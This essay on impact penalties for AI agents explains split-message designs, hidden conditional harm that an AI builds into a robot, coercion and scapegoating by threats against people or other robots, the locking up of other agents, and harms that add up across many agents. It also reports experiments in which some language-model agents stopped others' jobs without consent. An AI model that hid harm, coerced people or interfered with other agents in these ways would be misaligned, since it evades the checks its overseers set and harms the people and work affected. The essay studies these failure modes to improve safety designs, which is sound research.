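Whether $Q$ is 0 or 1, Alice's bit is 1 in one of the two possible rows, so anyone who sees only that bit learns nothing about $Q$. Bob's bit doesn't depend on $Q$ at all. The secrecy depends on the answer to the filler question being equally likely to be yes or no. If $K$ were 1 with probability 90%, someone who began with even odds on $Q$ would be 90% sure of its value after seeing Alice's bit.

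Repeating the trick with a new filler question for each bit would split a message of any length between Alice and Bob, but it would also remove a safeguard. If Bob is off, people can still read Alice's x-coordinate, so the penalty discourages Alice from hiding anything harmful in it. An encoded message looks like noise until somebody combines it with Bob's, so the penalty cannot distinguish a harmless message from a dangerous one. Only the task reward $u_A$ would then give Alice a reason to keep the content honest. Armstrong called the generalisation interesting and said the next step was to let the AIs interact more with the world.

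### Whether false belief does all the work

Several readers thought the design was merely a way of fooling an AI. One argued that if designers can make an AI act on an assumption despite the evidence, they don't need to divide the coordinates, and if they can't, mentioning a second AI won't help.

Armstrong's answer to the charge of deception was that Alice needs no false beliefs. His post *Utility vs Probability* compares two actions, $\alpha$ and $\omega$, when the AI cannot affect whether $Y$ occurs. Write $\Delta_Y$ for the advantage of $\alpha$ over $\omega$ if $Y$ occurs and $\Delta_{\neg Y}$ for its advantage if $Y$ does not. The overall advantage is

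$$P(Y)\,\Delta_Y+P(\neg Y)\,\Delta_{\neg Y}.$$

Doubling $\Delta_Y$ has the same effect on the AI's choice as doubling the odds of $Y$. Multiplying $\Delta_Y$ by 0, as Alice's constant $c$ does, makes the AI behave as if $Y$ were impossible, although its estimate of $P(Y)$ stays correct.

The equivalence fails if Alice can influence whether Bob is on, because the value of $c$ then matters. Alice gains by disabling Bob if $c$ is lower than the utility she expects with Bob off, and by making sure that Bob runs if $c$ is higher. Armstrong suggests setting $c$ equal to that expected utility, which requires access to the AI's own probability estimates. Even then, news that arrives before the event can make them unequal again.

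When asked what the second coordinate adds, Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid defining hard concepts such as "Deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world." Reduced impact seems easier to define, false belief is much easier, and combining the two might give the desired result without defining the harder concept.

The reply is a large concession, because the design depends mostly on the assumption about Bob. But splitting the coordinates between two AIs still helps. Designers could instead ask one AI for both coordinates and have it assume that nobody will read its message. The message would then have no effect in any world used to calculate the penalty, so the penalty would not limit its content. In the two-AI design, people still read Alice's half when Bob is off, so the penalty still limits what she can write.

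It is also unclear whether "the correct x-coordinate" is itself an easy concept. In a reply to Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, which shared the paper, Vanessa Kosoy argued that designers with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could have a safe mathematical system solve the problem without the two AIs. An AI that had to work out the physics for itself, she argued, might get the coordinate right by influencing the world in some unintended way.

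### Harm that waits for the other AI

Armstrong soon found what he called a critical flaw. Instead of answering directly, Alice could build a robot that outputs the correct x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. If Bob is off, this robot behaves exactly like one that always outputs the coordinate, so Alice gets the same reward and the same penalty for either. If Bob is on, Alice's utility is $c$ for either robot. $U_A$ therefore gives Alice no reason to build the safe robot, even if the other would do terrible damage when Bob is on, which he almost certainly is.

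This can happen even if Alice intends no harm. Armstrong's *The president didn't die*, from June 2015, considers whether an AI that is safe if the US president dies on 1 April will also be safe if he lives. In the example, the vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office. An AI with the rule "if the vice president becomes president, launch a coup" prevents the war if the president dies and does nothing if he lives. The rule "launch a coup on 2 April" has the same effect if the president dies, but if he lives, the AI overthrows a harmless government. An AI that designers have checked only in worlds where the president dies could be following either rule.

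Armstrong's suggested repair adds a third term to Alice's utility, alongside the task and the penalty. Under this term, Alice should produce output that would not let a superintelligent observer work out that she assumed Bob had not been switched on, even if the observer saw all her output and knew she had assumed that some event had not happened. A robot whose program holds no trace of Bob's being switched on should behave the same way whether Bob is on or off, so if it is harmless with Bob off, it should also be harmless with Bob on.

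Armstrong adapted the idea from his *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which begins with a child who must play quietly and knows a parent will look in at midnight. Being quiet for only two minutes around midnight reveals when the check takes place, while being quiet all evening reveals much less. Obeying only the letter of a rule tends to reveal what the rule is, so Armstrong hoped that a ban on revealing it would produce obedience to its spirit.

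He admitted that the repair for the laser was incomplete. A later note on *Restrictions that are hard to hack* goes further and says the underlying method doesn't seem to work as stated. If the hidden rule is that all paperclips must contain gold, an AI could aim for paperclips of a certain commercial value, or it could leave the iron unpurified so that a few gold atoms remain. Both approaches hide the rule but lead to very different behaviour.

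### Robots that can see each other

The original design also requires the AIs to stay ignorant of each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say it fails if Alice and Bob are robots that move around and meet. Suppose Alice sees Bob rolling towards the laser. Only worlds where Bob is off affect Alice's utility, so Alice has to plan for worlds in which Bob is off yet appears to be moving, perhaps because Alice's camera is faulty or somebody has built a replica of Bob. The best plan for such worlds may have nothing to do with aiming a laser, and Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour is likely to become undefined.

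*The president didn't die* takes this kind of reasoning further. If an AI must assume the president is dead when he is plainly alive, it has to suppose that a conspiracy is hiding his death. Each time it fails to find the conspiracy, it infers that the conspiracy is larger and more powerful. If the evidence against a conspiracy became overwhelming, the AI would doubt the laws of physics instead. Such an AI might be perfectly safe in a world of hidden conspiracies, but it does not operate in such a world.

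As an alternative, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice derive general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", from worlds where Bob is off. Alice would then build a robot that follows those concepts whether or not it meets Bob. The robot must not learn that low impact includes withholding the correct coordinates. They think designers could prevent this, for example by exempting the asteroid's deflection from the penalty. They have no answer for the concept "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts", which correctly describes low impact in every world where Bob is off but permits a war in the real world, where Bob is on.

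Banning concepts that contain an "if" of this kind is an obvious response, but a difficult one to carry out. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, another of Armstrong's posts, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green at certain times and blue at all others, and bleen if it is blue at those times and green at all others. Both definitions look artificial beside plain "green", but someone who starts with grue and bleen would find green artificial, because they would have to define it as grue at those times and bleen at all others. The form of a definition therefore doesn't show which concept is the natural one. Armstrong suggests looking at the evidence people expect to find. They can usually learn an object's colour without learning the time, but to learn whether it is currently grue they need to know both.

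*Grue, bleen and natural categories* turns this into a test. For a concept $Z$ and a piece of evidence $e$, compute

$$L(e)=\log\frac{P(Y\wedge Z\mid e)\,P(\neg Y\wedge\neg Z\mid e)}{P(Y\wedge\neg Z\mid e)\,P(\neg Y\wedge Z\mid e)}.$$

If $Z$ is natural relative to $Y$, $L(e)$ should be about the same for all the evidence the AI expects to meet, so the test looks for a low variance. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob being on and a war breaking out are independent events, each with probability ½. If $Z$ is "there is a war", the fraction is 1. A news report that raises the probability of war to 90% leaves it at 1, because the report is just as convincing whether Bob is on or off. Now let $Z$ be "there is a war and Bob is on, or there is peace and Bob is off". The fraction starts at 1 again, but after the same report it is

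$$\frac{0.45\times0.45}{0.05\times0.05}=81.$$

The test correctly rejects this concept. Armstrong added a further condition to exclude concepts made by mixing natural and unnatural ones, but he was unsure of it. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* also warns that a powerful AI could change which concepts pass by changing the available evidence. It could smash the clocks, hide everything in boxes and put up detectors that report only whether an object is currently bleen. Armstrong remained interested in extending concepts beyond the situations they came from. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces this idea with the concept of mass, which people had to extend when they learned of special relativity.

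Armstrong applied the test to the laser in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. Each AI now builds a robot and must define the robot's goals using variables that pass the test. The probability of any value of these variables must also differ by no more than a factor of 100 between worlds where the other AI is on and worlds where it is off. Seeing the other robot move is vastly more likely if the other AI is on, so the robot's goals cannot refer to that observation. Armstrong assumes that a correctly aimed laser makes an asteroid collision about ten times less likely, which is within the limit. The robots could therefore meet, carry on as before and deflect the asteroid.

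Armstrong wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound, and the discussion below the post exposed a serious weakness. A limit of 100 also permits a robot that makes nuclear war 100 times more likely. One participant admitted that this "might be the fatal flaw". A possible fix, also from the discussion, is to lower the limit to 2 and exempt a public announcement that the asteroid has missed. But a limit of 2 still lets the robots double the risk of a war, and the exemption requires the designers to name the large effect they want and excuse it from the penalty. Armstrong had introduced the second AI to avoid having to do that.

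## Many AIs whose separate effects are negligible

The laser hits the asteroid because the two coordinates work only in combination, but AIs can also produce a large joint effect when their actions don't depend on each other. One of the known problems Armstrong and Levinstein list at the end of their paper is that a series of low-impact AIs may together have a large impact although no single AI does. This can happen when harms simply add up. The individual inaction and others-off baselines then both penalise each agent by the right amount, which restrains each agent but doesn't limit how many agents there are.

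### Small harms that each agent finds worthwhile

Suppose a delivery robot can follow a path around a lawn or cut across the grass. Cutting across saves time worth 0.1 in reward and causes wear of 0.01. At a penalty weight of 1, the robot gains 0.09 by crossing, so it crosses. The designer will accept a total wear of 1. A hundred robots reach that limit and a thousand cause ten times that much, even though each robot is penalised in full for its own wear.

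The same arithmetic applies to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalised reward, $u-\mu R$. Write $u_{\max}$ for the cap on $u$. If doing nothing earns 0 and costs 0, an AI will not accept an impact above $u_{\max}/\mu$, because the penalty would then exceed any reward it could earn. With $n$ such AIs, the total impact they may accept is

$$n\,\frac{u_{\max}}{\mu},$$

which grows in proportion to their number.

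A thousand crossings save 100 units of reward and cause 10 units of wear, which would be a worthwhile trade if the weight reflected the grass's real value. But designers use impact penalties because they can't say in advance which changes would be bad, as Armstrong and Levinstein stress. The designer picks a weight that keeps one AI's total effect small, and that choice doesn't indicate whether a thousand times the effect is acceptable.

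### Effects that disappear in the noise

In the lawn example, each robot receives at least some penalty. Under some measures of impact, it might receive almost none. Any action rearranges particles somewhere, so Armstrong and Levinstein need a way to ignore trivial differences. One of their proposals is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to compare how likely each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off. The AI's own electricity use can't be one of these quantities, because it would reveal whether the AI was on. A whole county's electricity use could be, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

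Another proposal treats undetectability as the mark of low impact. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. To make this exact, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that receives a growing random sample of data from the future, perhaps 50 years on. They ask what proportion of the data it would need before the expected likelihood ratio between "the AI was on" and "the AI was off", in either direction, exceeds 10. An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough. (Their formula sets the penalty $R$ equal to this proportion, which would punish an AI for being hard to detect. The penalty has to fall as the proportion rises.)

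Suppose this measure is applied to a single reading of a normally distributed quantity, and the AIs shift the quantity's average by $\delta$ standard deviations. The expected likelihood ratio, given that the AIs were on, is $e^{\delta^2}$. One AI that shifts the average by 0.05 standard deviations produces a ratio of 1.0025, and someone who started from even odds and used the reading to guess whether the AI had been on would be right 51% of the time. If 100 AIs each shift the average by 0.05 in the same direction, the total shift is 5 standard deviations, the ratio is about 72 billion, and the guess is right 99.4% of the time. The ratio first exceeds the threshold of 10 with 31 AIs.

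Assuming that the others are on does not help, because removing one AI from the hundred only moves the average from 5 to 4.95, which is as hard to detect as a move from 0.05 to 0. The individual inaction and others-off baselines therefore both miss the combined effect, while the joint inaction baseline captures it. If each AI pushed up or down at random, the total would typically be about 0.5 standard deviations rather than 5, but AIs that run the same software on similar tasks are more likely to push the same way.

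How much of the group's effect the separate penalties miss depends on the measure. The comparison based on combinations of values grows roughly in proportion to a small shift, so 100 AIs receive 100 small penalties, much like the robots on the lawn. The logarithm of the expected ratio grows with the square of the shift, so the AIs score 0.0025 each, or 0.25 in total, while the group as a whole scores 25. With a hard cut-off at a ratio of 10, each AI scores zero.

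Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest checking whether knowing that a particular AI was on helps predict the future more than knowing other facts does. With 100 similar AIs, knowing that one was on is exactly as informative as knowing that any other was, so none would stand out.

They give an example of a large effect that they think should not count. An AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who changes his vote partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and the election turns on that vote. In a race this close, many minor events could have decided the result, and the AI could not have predicted it. That seems right for one breakfast. But if 10,000 AIs each serve one voter apricots, and apricots make each voter one percentage point more likely to choose a certain candidate, that candidate gains 100 votes on average, which someone could predict before the polls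 open.

### Making each AI indifferent to the others

Armstrong and Levinstein propose, in one sentence, making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs. For the method, they cite the post *Utility vs Probability*, which is also the source of the constant $c$ in the laser design. With $n$ AIs, each AI's task reward and penalty would count only if all the others were off; otherwise it would receive $c$.

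This removes the motive to coordinate. Suppose one AI could leave notes to help a second AI finish a project too large for either to take on alone under its penalty. If the second AI is on, the first receives $c$ whether or not it leaves the notes. If the second AI is off, nobody finishes the project. So the first AI has no reason to split a large plan into small pieces for others to complete.

Indifference does not prevent accidental accumulation, which needs no motive. An indifferent robot chooses its route as if it were alone. It would still gain 0.1 by crossing the lawn and lose 0.01 to the penalty, so it crosses, as do the other 999. An AI that would shift a quantity by 0.05 standard deviations with the others off also goes ahead, because that effect is too small to notice. Indifference also prevents the AIs from using information that might have stopped them. The 31st AI may be able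 to see that the average has already moved by 1.5 standard deviations, but it has to choose as if no other AI had moved it.

The laser design relies on the same indifference to produce a joint effect that either AI's penalty would rule out, so indifference can't protect against large joint effects in general. People choose the two tasks in the laser design so that their results combine usefully, but the side effects of a thousand separate tasks combine in ways nobody has chosen.

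Large groups also make the condition "all the other AIs are off" extremely unlikely. If each AI's start signal fails independently one time in 1,000, the chance that 99 others are all off is $10^{-297}$. In theory this doesn't change which action is best, because the same factor multiplies the value of every action, but in practice each AI would be planning for a world that will almost certainly never exist. Designers could instead use a random device that, one time in 1,000, starts only one AI, chosen at random from the hundred. Each AI would then run alone with probability $10^{-5}$.

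A reader of *Utility vs Probability* asked why changing an AI's utility should be any safer than giving it false beliefs, since both lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong first replied that an AI that thinks it is in an impossible world seems more dangerous than one that thinks it cannot improve or worsen its world. He then admitted that his real reason was that all the false-belief proposals he had heard seemed to fail. He later gave the better reason that changing one probability means changing many related ones to keep them consistent, while changing the utility does not. This matters more in a large group, because a belief that 99 running AIs are off would conflict with much other evidence.

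Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy "a patch for a particular issue" and would prefer a proof that no further problems exist. They warn that people who keep patching an idea stop when they run out of reasons to think it unsafe, which may happen before it is safe.

### A heavier penalty or a shared budget

A designer who wants to limit the total impact could raise the penalty weight as the number of agents grows, or set a budget for the total and divide it among the agents. In the lawn example, a limit of 1 allows 100 crossings.

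With 1,000 identical robots, no weight produces that result. Below a weight of 10, the penalty for crossing is less than the 0.1 a robot gains, so all of them cross and the wear is 10, while above 10 none of them cross. If the designer sets the weight at a tenth of the number of robots, 99 robots all cross but 101 all stay on the path. Armstrong and Levinstein feared a sudden jump from inaction to danger with one AI. The jump is worse here because identical AIs would all make it together.

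In a mixed fleet, the penalty weight can separate robots that gain more by crossing from those that gain less. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 robots carry urgent goods and gain 0.5 by crossing, while the other 950 gain 0.1 as before. The table shows the reward gained by crossing before any penalty.

| Rule | Robots that cross | Total wear | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 120 |
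| Weight of 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Weight of 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 1, equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 1, first come, first served | 100 | 1 | 12 on average |
| Budget of 1, largest gains first | 100 | 1 | 30 |

A weight of 20 works well because the penalty for crossing is then 0.2, and only the urgent robots gain enough to outweigh it, so nobody has to identify them. But to choose 20, the designer must know roughly how many robots gain how much. If the designer knows only that there are 1,000 robots and that none can gain more than 0.5, the formula above requires a weight of 500 to guarantee the limit, and at that weight no robot crosses.

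Raising the weight can also prevent a lot of useful work. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested single agents in a world of static and randomly changing patterns, and an impact penalty almost always reduced their performance. On a navigation task, relatively mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without improving its safety score. The penalty also led the agent to destroy newly generated patterns, much as the restaurant robot knocked the sushi off its belt. A weight that rises with the number of agents would strengthen this perverse incentive in every agent.

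Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. This is not evidence that those agents carry impact penalties. If that many agents all pushed one quantity the same way, each would have to keep its shift below about 0.00007 standard deviations for the total to stay below 2 standard deviations. Measuring an average that precisely takes about 225 million independent readings. For lasting damage, the designer would also have to count agents that had already finished, so 30,000 would be too low.

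Checking actions one at a time, like penalising agents one at a time, can miss effects that are negligible separately but significant together. Anthropic screens every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic also reviews agents' activity afterwards, and it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

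A shared budget limits the total directly, so the designer needs to know less about how agents respond to a weight. But someone has to decide how much total impact is acceptable, keep a running count and allocate what remains. Equal shares of the lawn budget come to 0.001 per robot, a tenth of one crossing, so every robot keeps to the path and the budget goes unused. Allocating it well requires knowing how much each robot would gain. The count also has to include effects too small to detect. If the meter rounds each shift of 0.05 down to zero, the budget never runs out. For quantities that can move either way, the meter should add the signed shifts before applying any cut-off, so that opposite shifts cancel.

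Leaving agents to share a budget among themselves may work badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with computing budgets, measured in the tokens that language models process. Each of 4 to 16 researchers had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the shared overnight budget was too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted at least once fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

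Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but the largest teams did not. This fits the lawn example, where ranking the robots by gain raises the reward from about 12 units to 30 on the same budget. An impact budget would be harder to share than a token budget, because a computer can count tokens exactly and refuse a request when they run out. It can only estimate impact, and the damage may appear after the agent has acted.

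A shared budget can also give agents a reason to interfere with each other. In the same experiments, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Under a shared impact budget, an agent that stopped another from acting would likewise have more of the budget left for itself, so it would have the same incentive to interfere as a clingy agent.

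## One agent pushes the vase and another breaks it

Turner proposed an impact measure called whitelisting, which penalised an agent for every change that wasn't on a list of permitted ones. The penalty also covered unlisted changes made by people, so the agent gained by preventing them. In 2018, before he proposed AUP, Turner tried to remove this incentive for clinginess by finding a baseline that penalises an agent only for its own effects.

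When agents act over many turns and react to each other, one agent can set up a harm that another completes. Turner illustrates the difficulty with a forest fire in California. Someone might light it, persuade another person to light it, incite them without meaning to, set off a chain of events that convinces them, or cause some tiny disturbance that leads to a fire much later. In all five cases the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise, so a comparison with inaction treats them alike. Turner's first impression was that people distinguish these cases because they are unsure what their actions will lead to. An agent that could foresee everything would not have that reason to distinguish them.

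### What Turner assumes

The setting is a stochastic game, in which several players choose actions each turn, and those actions and the current state determine how likely each next state is. Turner writes it as $\langle I,S,A,P,g\rangle$, where $I$ is the set of players, $S$ the set of states, $A$ the actions open to each player, $P$ the probabilities of moving between states and $g$ the payoffs. $M$ is the machine, and $H$ is a human or, if necessary, everyone else. Each sees the other's earlier actions and can always take the no-op.

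A policy $\pi^M$ specifies $M$'s action in each state. Under $\pi^M_{:t}$, $M$ follows $\pi^M$ for the first $t$ turns and takes the no-op from then on, so under $\pi^M_{:0}$ it does nothing. The set $\text{effects}(\pi^H,\pi^M)$ contains all side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur if the two players follow those policies. A minus sign between two such sets gives the effects in the first that are not in the second.

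Turner assumes that $M$ can identify every relevant agent in its environment, which he thought would be hard to guarantee but saw no way to avoid. He also assumes that $M$ can reason sensibly about what each agent would have done in other circumstances, even though it is logically impossible for a deterministic program to act differently in the same situation. Finally, he assumes that $M$ perfectly predicts the other agents and the results of its own actions, so better predictions would not fix a baseline that fails under these assumptions.

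### Three counterfactuals

The naive counterfactual compares what happens with what would have happened if $M$ had done nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi^H,\pi^M)-\text{effects}(\pi^H,\pi^M_{:0}).$$

This works in a game with a single turn. In Turner's example, a control panel has two buttons. One razes a city for a utility of 0.001, and the other does nothing. If $M$ razes the city, the destruction appears only in the first set, so $M$ is penalised for it. Because $H$ has no time to react, the subtraction leaves exactly what $M$ caused. The method is the individual inaction baseline applied to a set of effects instead of a number.

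With more turns, $H$ can change its action in response to $M$. Suppose $M$ presses a harmless green button on turn 1, and $H$ sees this and presses a red button on turn 2 that breaks a vase. If $M$ had done nothing, $H$ would not have pressed the red button. The broken vase therefore appears only in the first set, and $M$ is penalised for a choice that $H$ made.

Turner's stationary iterative counterfactual corrects this. In the imagined world $M$ does nothing, but $H$ acts as if it had watched $M$ carry out its plan. With $\pi^H|\pi^M$ for the actions $H$ would choose after seeing $M$ follow $\pi^M$, the penalised effects are

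$$\text{effects}(\pi^H,\pi^M)-\text{effects}(\pi^H|\pi^M,\;\pi^M_{:0}).$$

$H$ now presses the red button in both worlds, so the broken vase cancels out. An environment is "stationary" if earlier actions never change which later actions are available or what they do. The red button satisfies this condition because it works whether or not anyone has pressed the green one.

That condition fails when somebody has to reach the vase. In Turner's next example, $M$ pushes the vase to the left and $H$ then decides to break it, which $H$ could not have done if the vase had stayed where it was. In the imagined world, $H$ makes the same movements where there is no vase to hit. The vase therefore survives there, and $M$ is again penalised for $H$'s decision.

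The iterative counterfactual handles this case by examining one turn at a time. For each turn $t$, it compares a world in which $M$ takes its action on that turn with a world in which $M$ stops just before it:

$$\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\text{effects}(\pi^H_{:t},\pi^M_{:t})-\text{effects}(\pi^H_{:t},\pi^M_{:t-1})\Big].$$

On turn 1, the vase has been pushed in one simulation and is in its original place in the other. It doesn't break in either, because nobody acts afterwards. By turn 2 the push has happened in both simulations, so $H$ breaks the vase in both and the damage cancels out. $M$ is penalised at most for moving the vase. To exempt $H$'s choices, as Turner intends, the simulations have to stop both $H$ and $M$ after turn $t$. If $H$ kept reacting, the push on turn 1 would lead to a broken vase in one simulation but not the other, and $M$ would be penalised for the damage.

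This version can also charge for damage that never happens. If $M$ pushes a vase off a table and catches it in time, the simulation that stops after the push contains a broken vase. Turner therefore counts only those effects that also occur under the full plan:

$$\text{effects}(\pi^H,\pi^M)\cap\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\text{effects}(\pi^H_{:t},\pi^M_{:t})-\text{effects}(\pi^H_{:t},\pi^M_{:t-1})\Big].$$

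The simulations continue to the end of the plan, so if $M$ puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls much later, $M$ is still penalised, but only once. $M$ also avoids a penalty for an effect only if exactly the same effect would have happened anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit Earth, $M$ is still penalised for any destruction it causes, unless it damages the same objects in the same way and at the same moment as the asteroid would.

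### Restraining others or acting through them

The iterative counterfactual removes clinginess because $M$ is no longer penalised for what $H$ chooses to do. But $M$ can avoid the penalty by getting $H$ to cause the damage, which is called scapegoating. Turner describes two ways this could happen. If $M$ can influence $H$ only through what $H$ sees and hears, it can threaten $H$ with something terrible unless $H$ carries out $M$'s plan. If $M$ can directly affect $H$'s body or brain, it can use more direct coercion.

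Turner concluded that these baselines lie on a continuum. At one end, $M$ is held responsible for everything downstream of its actions, so it gains by depriving others of their freedom to act. At the other, $M$ is not held responsible for anything that others choose, which is safe only if nobody can corrupt them. To find a good point in between, a designer would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for reasons of their own after seeing $M$ do something. Turner saw no way to do that without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact penalties are supposed to work without such judgements.

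A reader described an AI that is asked to cure cancer and held fully responsible for the consequences. It finds the cure but keeps it secret, because every patient doctors treated with it would count as the AI's side effect. Turner agreed that this could happen and expected worse. He thought that combining the naive counterfactual with a whitelist enforces one agent's impact limit on everyone.

Another reader doubted that making the agent fully responsible for people's reactions would lead it to restrain them. Preventing people from acting is itself a large effect, the reader argued, so the penalty might instead teach the agent not to influence them unduly, which would be welcome. Turner answered that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. The reader also proposed a different trade-off for penalties that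 include reversible effects. A turn-by-turn baseline avoids offsetting but permits manipulation, while a comparison with total inaction discourages manipulation but permits offsetting. The reader suggested that some combination of the two might escape this trade-off, but did not specify one.

### When both robots carry the penalty

In Turner's games only $M$ carries a penalty, so when $H$ is blamed, neither player is penalised. Here both players are penalised robots, and we apply each counterfactual to both of them. A broken vase again counts as 10, the penalty weight is 1, and pressing a button or moving the vase counts as 0 in itself.

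In the button case, robot 1 presses the green button and robot 2 responds by pressing the red one. In the pushed-vase case, robot 1 moves the vase within reach and robot 2 breaks it. Robot 2 gets a penalty of 10 in both cases under all three counterfactuals, because the vase would have survived if robot 2 had done nothing on turn 2. Robot 1's penalty depends on what the designer holds fixed about robot 2. The naive counterfactual keeps the way robot 2 responds, so robot 2 reacts to robot 1's inaction. The stationary iterative counterfactual keeps robot 2's actions, even those that no longer make sense. The iterative counterfactual keeps robot 2's actions up to the present turn and replaces the rest with no-ops.

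Holding fixed how the other robot responds can also lower a robot's penalty. Suppose robot 1 knocks the vase over and breaks it while dusting a shelf on turn 1. Robot 2 is a spare that would have dusted the shelf on turn 2 if robot 1 had not, and it would have broken the vase too. If the designer counts only whether the vase is broken at the end, the naive counterfactual gives robot 1 no penalty, because the vase would have ended up broken even if robot 1 had done nothing. Robot 2 gets no penalty either, because it did nothing.

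| Counterfactual | What stays fixed about the other robot | Button: robots 1 and 2 (sum) | Pushed vase: robots 1 and 2 (sum) | Spare robot: robots 1 and 2 (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Its way of responding | 10 and 10 (20) | 10 and 10 (20) | 10 − 10 = 0 and 0 (0) |
| Stationary iterative | Its actions | 0 and 10 (10) | 10 and 10 (20) | 10 and 0 (10) |
| Iterative | Its actions so far, then no-ops | 0 and 10 (10) | 0 and 10 (10) | 10 and 0 (10) |

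Turner raised a version of the spare-robot problem in the discussion of his analysis. If an AI did nothing, its developers would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another variant. The baseline would then include whatever the next AI did. If the next AI were similar, it would also simulate the results of its own inaction, and Turner could not see where this chain of simulations would end. He thought the iterative formulation avoided the problem, and in the table it does, because the spare robot never gets a turn in the simulation.

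The iterative charges add up to 10 in all three cases. To see why, suppose only one robot moves on each turn. Let $h_t$ be the final damage if everyone acts as they really did up to turn $t$ and then stops. Without Turner's last correction, and with signed numbers in place of sets, the robot that moves on turn $t$ is charged $h_t-h_{t-1}$. The charges sum to the actual damage minus the damage if everyone had been idle throughout. The same was true when the robots joined one at a time, but here they join in the order in which they acted. Acting in sequence therefore prevents double counting of threshold harm. If one robot tilts the heavy vase and the other topples it a turn later, only the second robot is charged. For redundant harm, the robot that breaks the light vase first is charged 10, and a robot that strikes the fragments afterwards is charged nothing.

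Turner's last correction changes the penalties when one robot undoes another's harm. Without it, if robot 1 pushes the vase off a table and robot 2 catches it, the signed penalties are 10 for robot 1 and −10 for robot 2. With the correction, both penalties are 0 because no vase broke. Robot 1's penalty then depends on what robot 2 does next, so robot 1 benefits from keeping robot 2 close enough to catch the vase, even if robot 2 has work elsewhere.

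Even when the total penalty is right, it may fall on the wrong robot. Suppose robot 1 would gain 8 from having the vase broken, but would incur a penalty of 10 for breaking it. It threatens to wreck robot 2's charging station, which is worth 20 to robot 2, unless robot 2 breaks the vase. Robot 2 gives in and incurs the penalty of 10. Robot 1 gains 8 and incurs no penalty, because it never has to carry out the threat. Without the threat, robot 2's own penalty would have kept it from breaking the vase. Using a penalised robot to break the vase is therefore harder than using Turner's unpenalised human, but the penalty stops protecting the vase once the threatened loss exceeds it.

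The naive counterfactual would penalise robot 1 by 10 for the threat, so robot 1 would not make it. But the same rule brings clinginess back. Suppose robot 1 gains 4 by moving a vase out of its way, and robot 2 will then break the vase for its own reasons. The penalty of 10 leaves robot 1 with a net loss of 6. If robot 1 can first lock robot 2 in a cupboard, losing 1 in time, it has a net gain of 3.

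A compromise would penalise robot 1 for part of what happens through robot 2. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through other agents, and proposes a sampling algorithm to estimate a counterfactual version of it. A designer could count this part at a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Robot 1's threat then earns $8-10w$, so it threatens robot 2 whenever $w$ is below 0.8. Moving the vase without locking up robot 2 earns $4-10w$, which is less than the 3 it earns by locking robot 2 up whenever $w$ is above 0.1. Robot 1 therefore does both at any weight between 0.1 and 0.8, and no weight prevents both the threat and the locking up.

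These numbers assume that the measure does not penalise robot 1 for the locking itself. If that penalty were more than 3, robot 1 would leave the vase alone at full weight and make no threats. Turner's second reader hoped for this outcome, but it requires the designer to set a penalty for one agent's interference with another, which Turner did not know how to do.

### Measures without designated agents

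When Turner proposed AUP, he wrote that the trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating had looked like strong evidence against any simple idea of impact, and that the mistake was to think about effects on the world. AUP instead measures changes in what the agent could achieve, whoever causes them, and Turner claimed that it gave no incentive for scapegoating.

In the discussion below that proposal, one participant distinguished two kinds of clinginess. Once an agent has acted, people's reactions become part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. Before it acts, the rollout includes the reactions it expects, so the agent prefers actions that lead people to change less. The participant thought the second effect was desirable because it also discourages the agent from causing damage indirectly. The person who replied agreed for an agent that behaved as a reasonable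 person would, but warned that an agent might restrict people's reactions in advance as severely as it could.

The reply added that scapegoating is possible only if a method explicitly assigns credit and its world model marks certain things as agents. Turner's iterative counterfactual does both, since it must identify which events are $H$'s choices to exempt them. A measure that treats both people and conveyor belts as parts of the environment has no such exemption for an agent to exploit.

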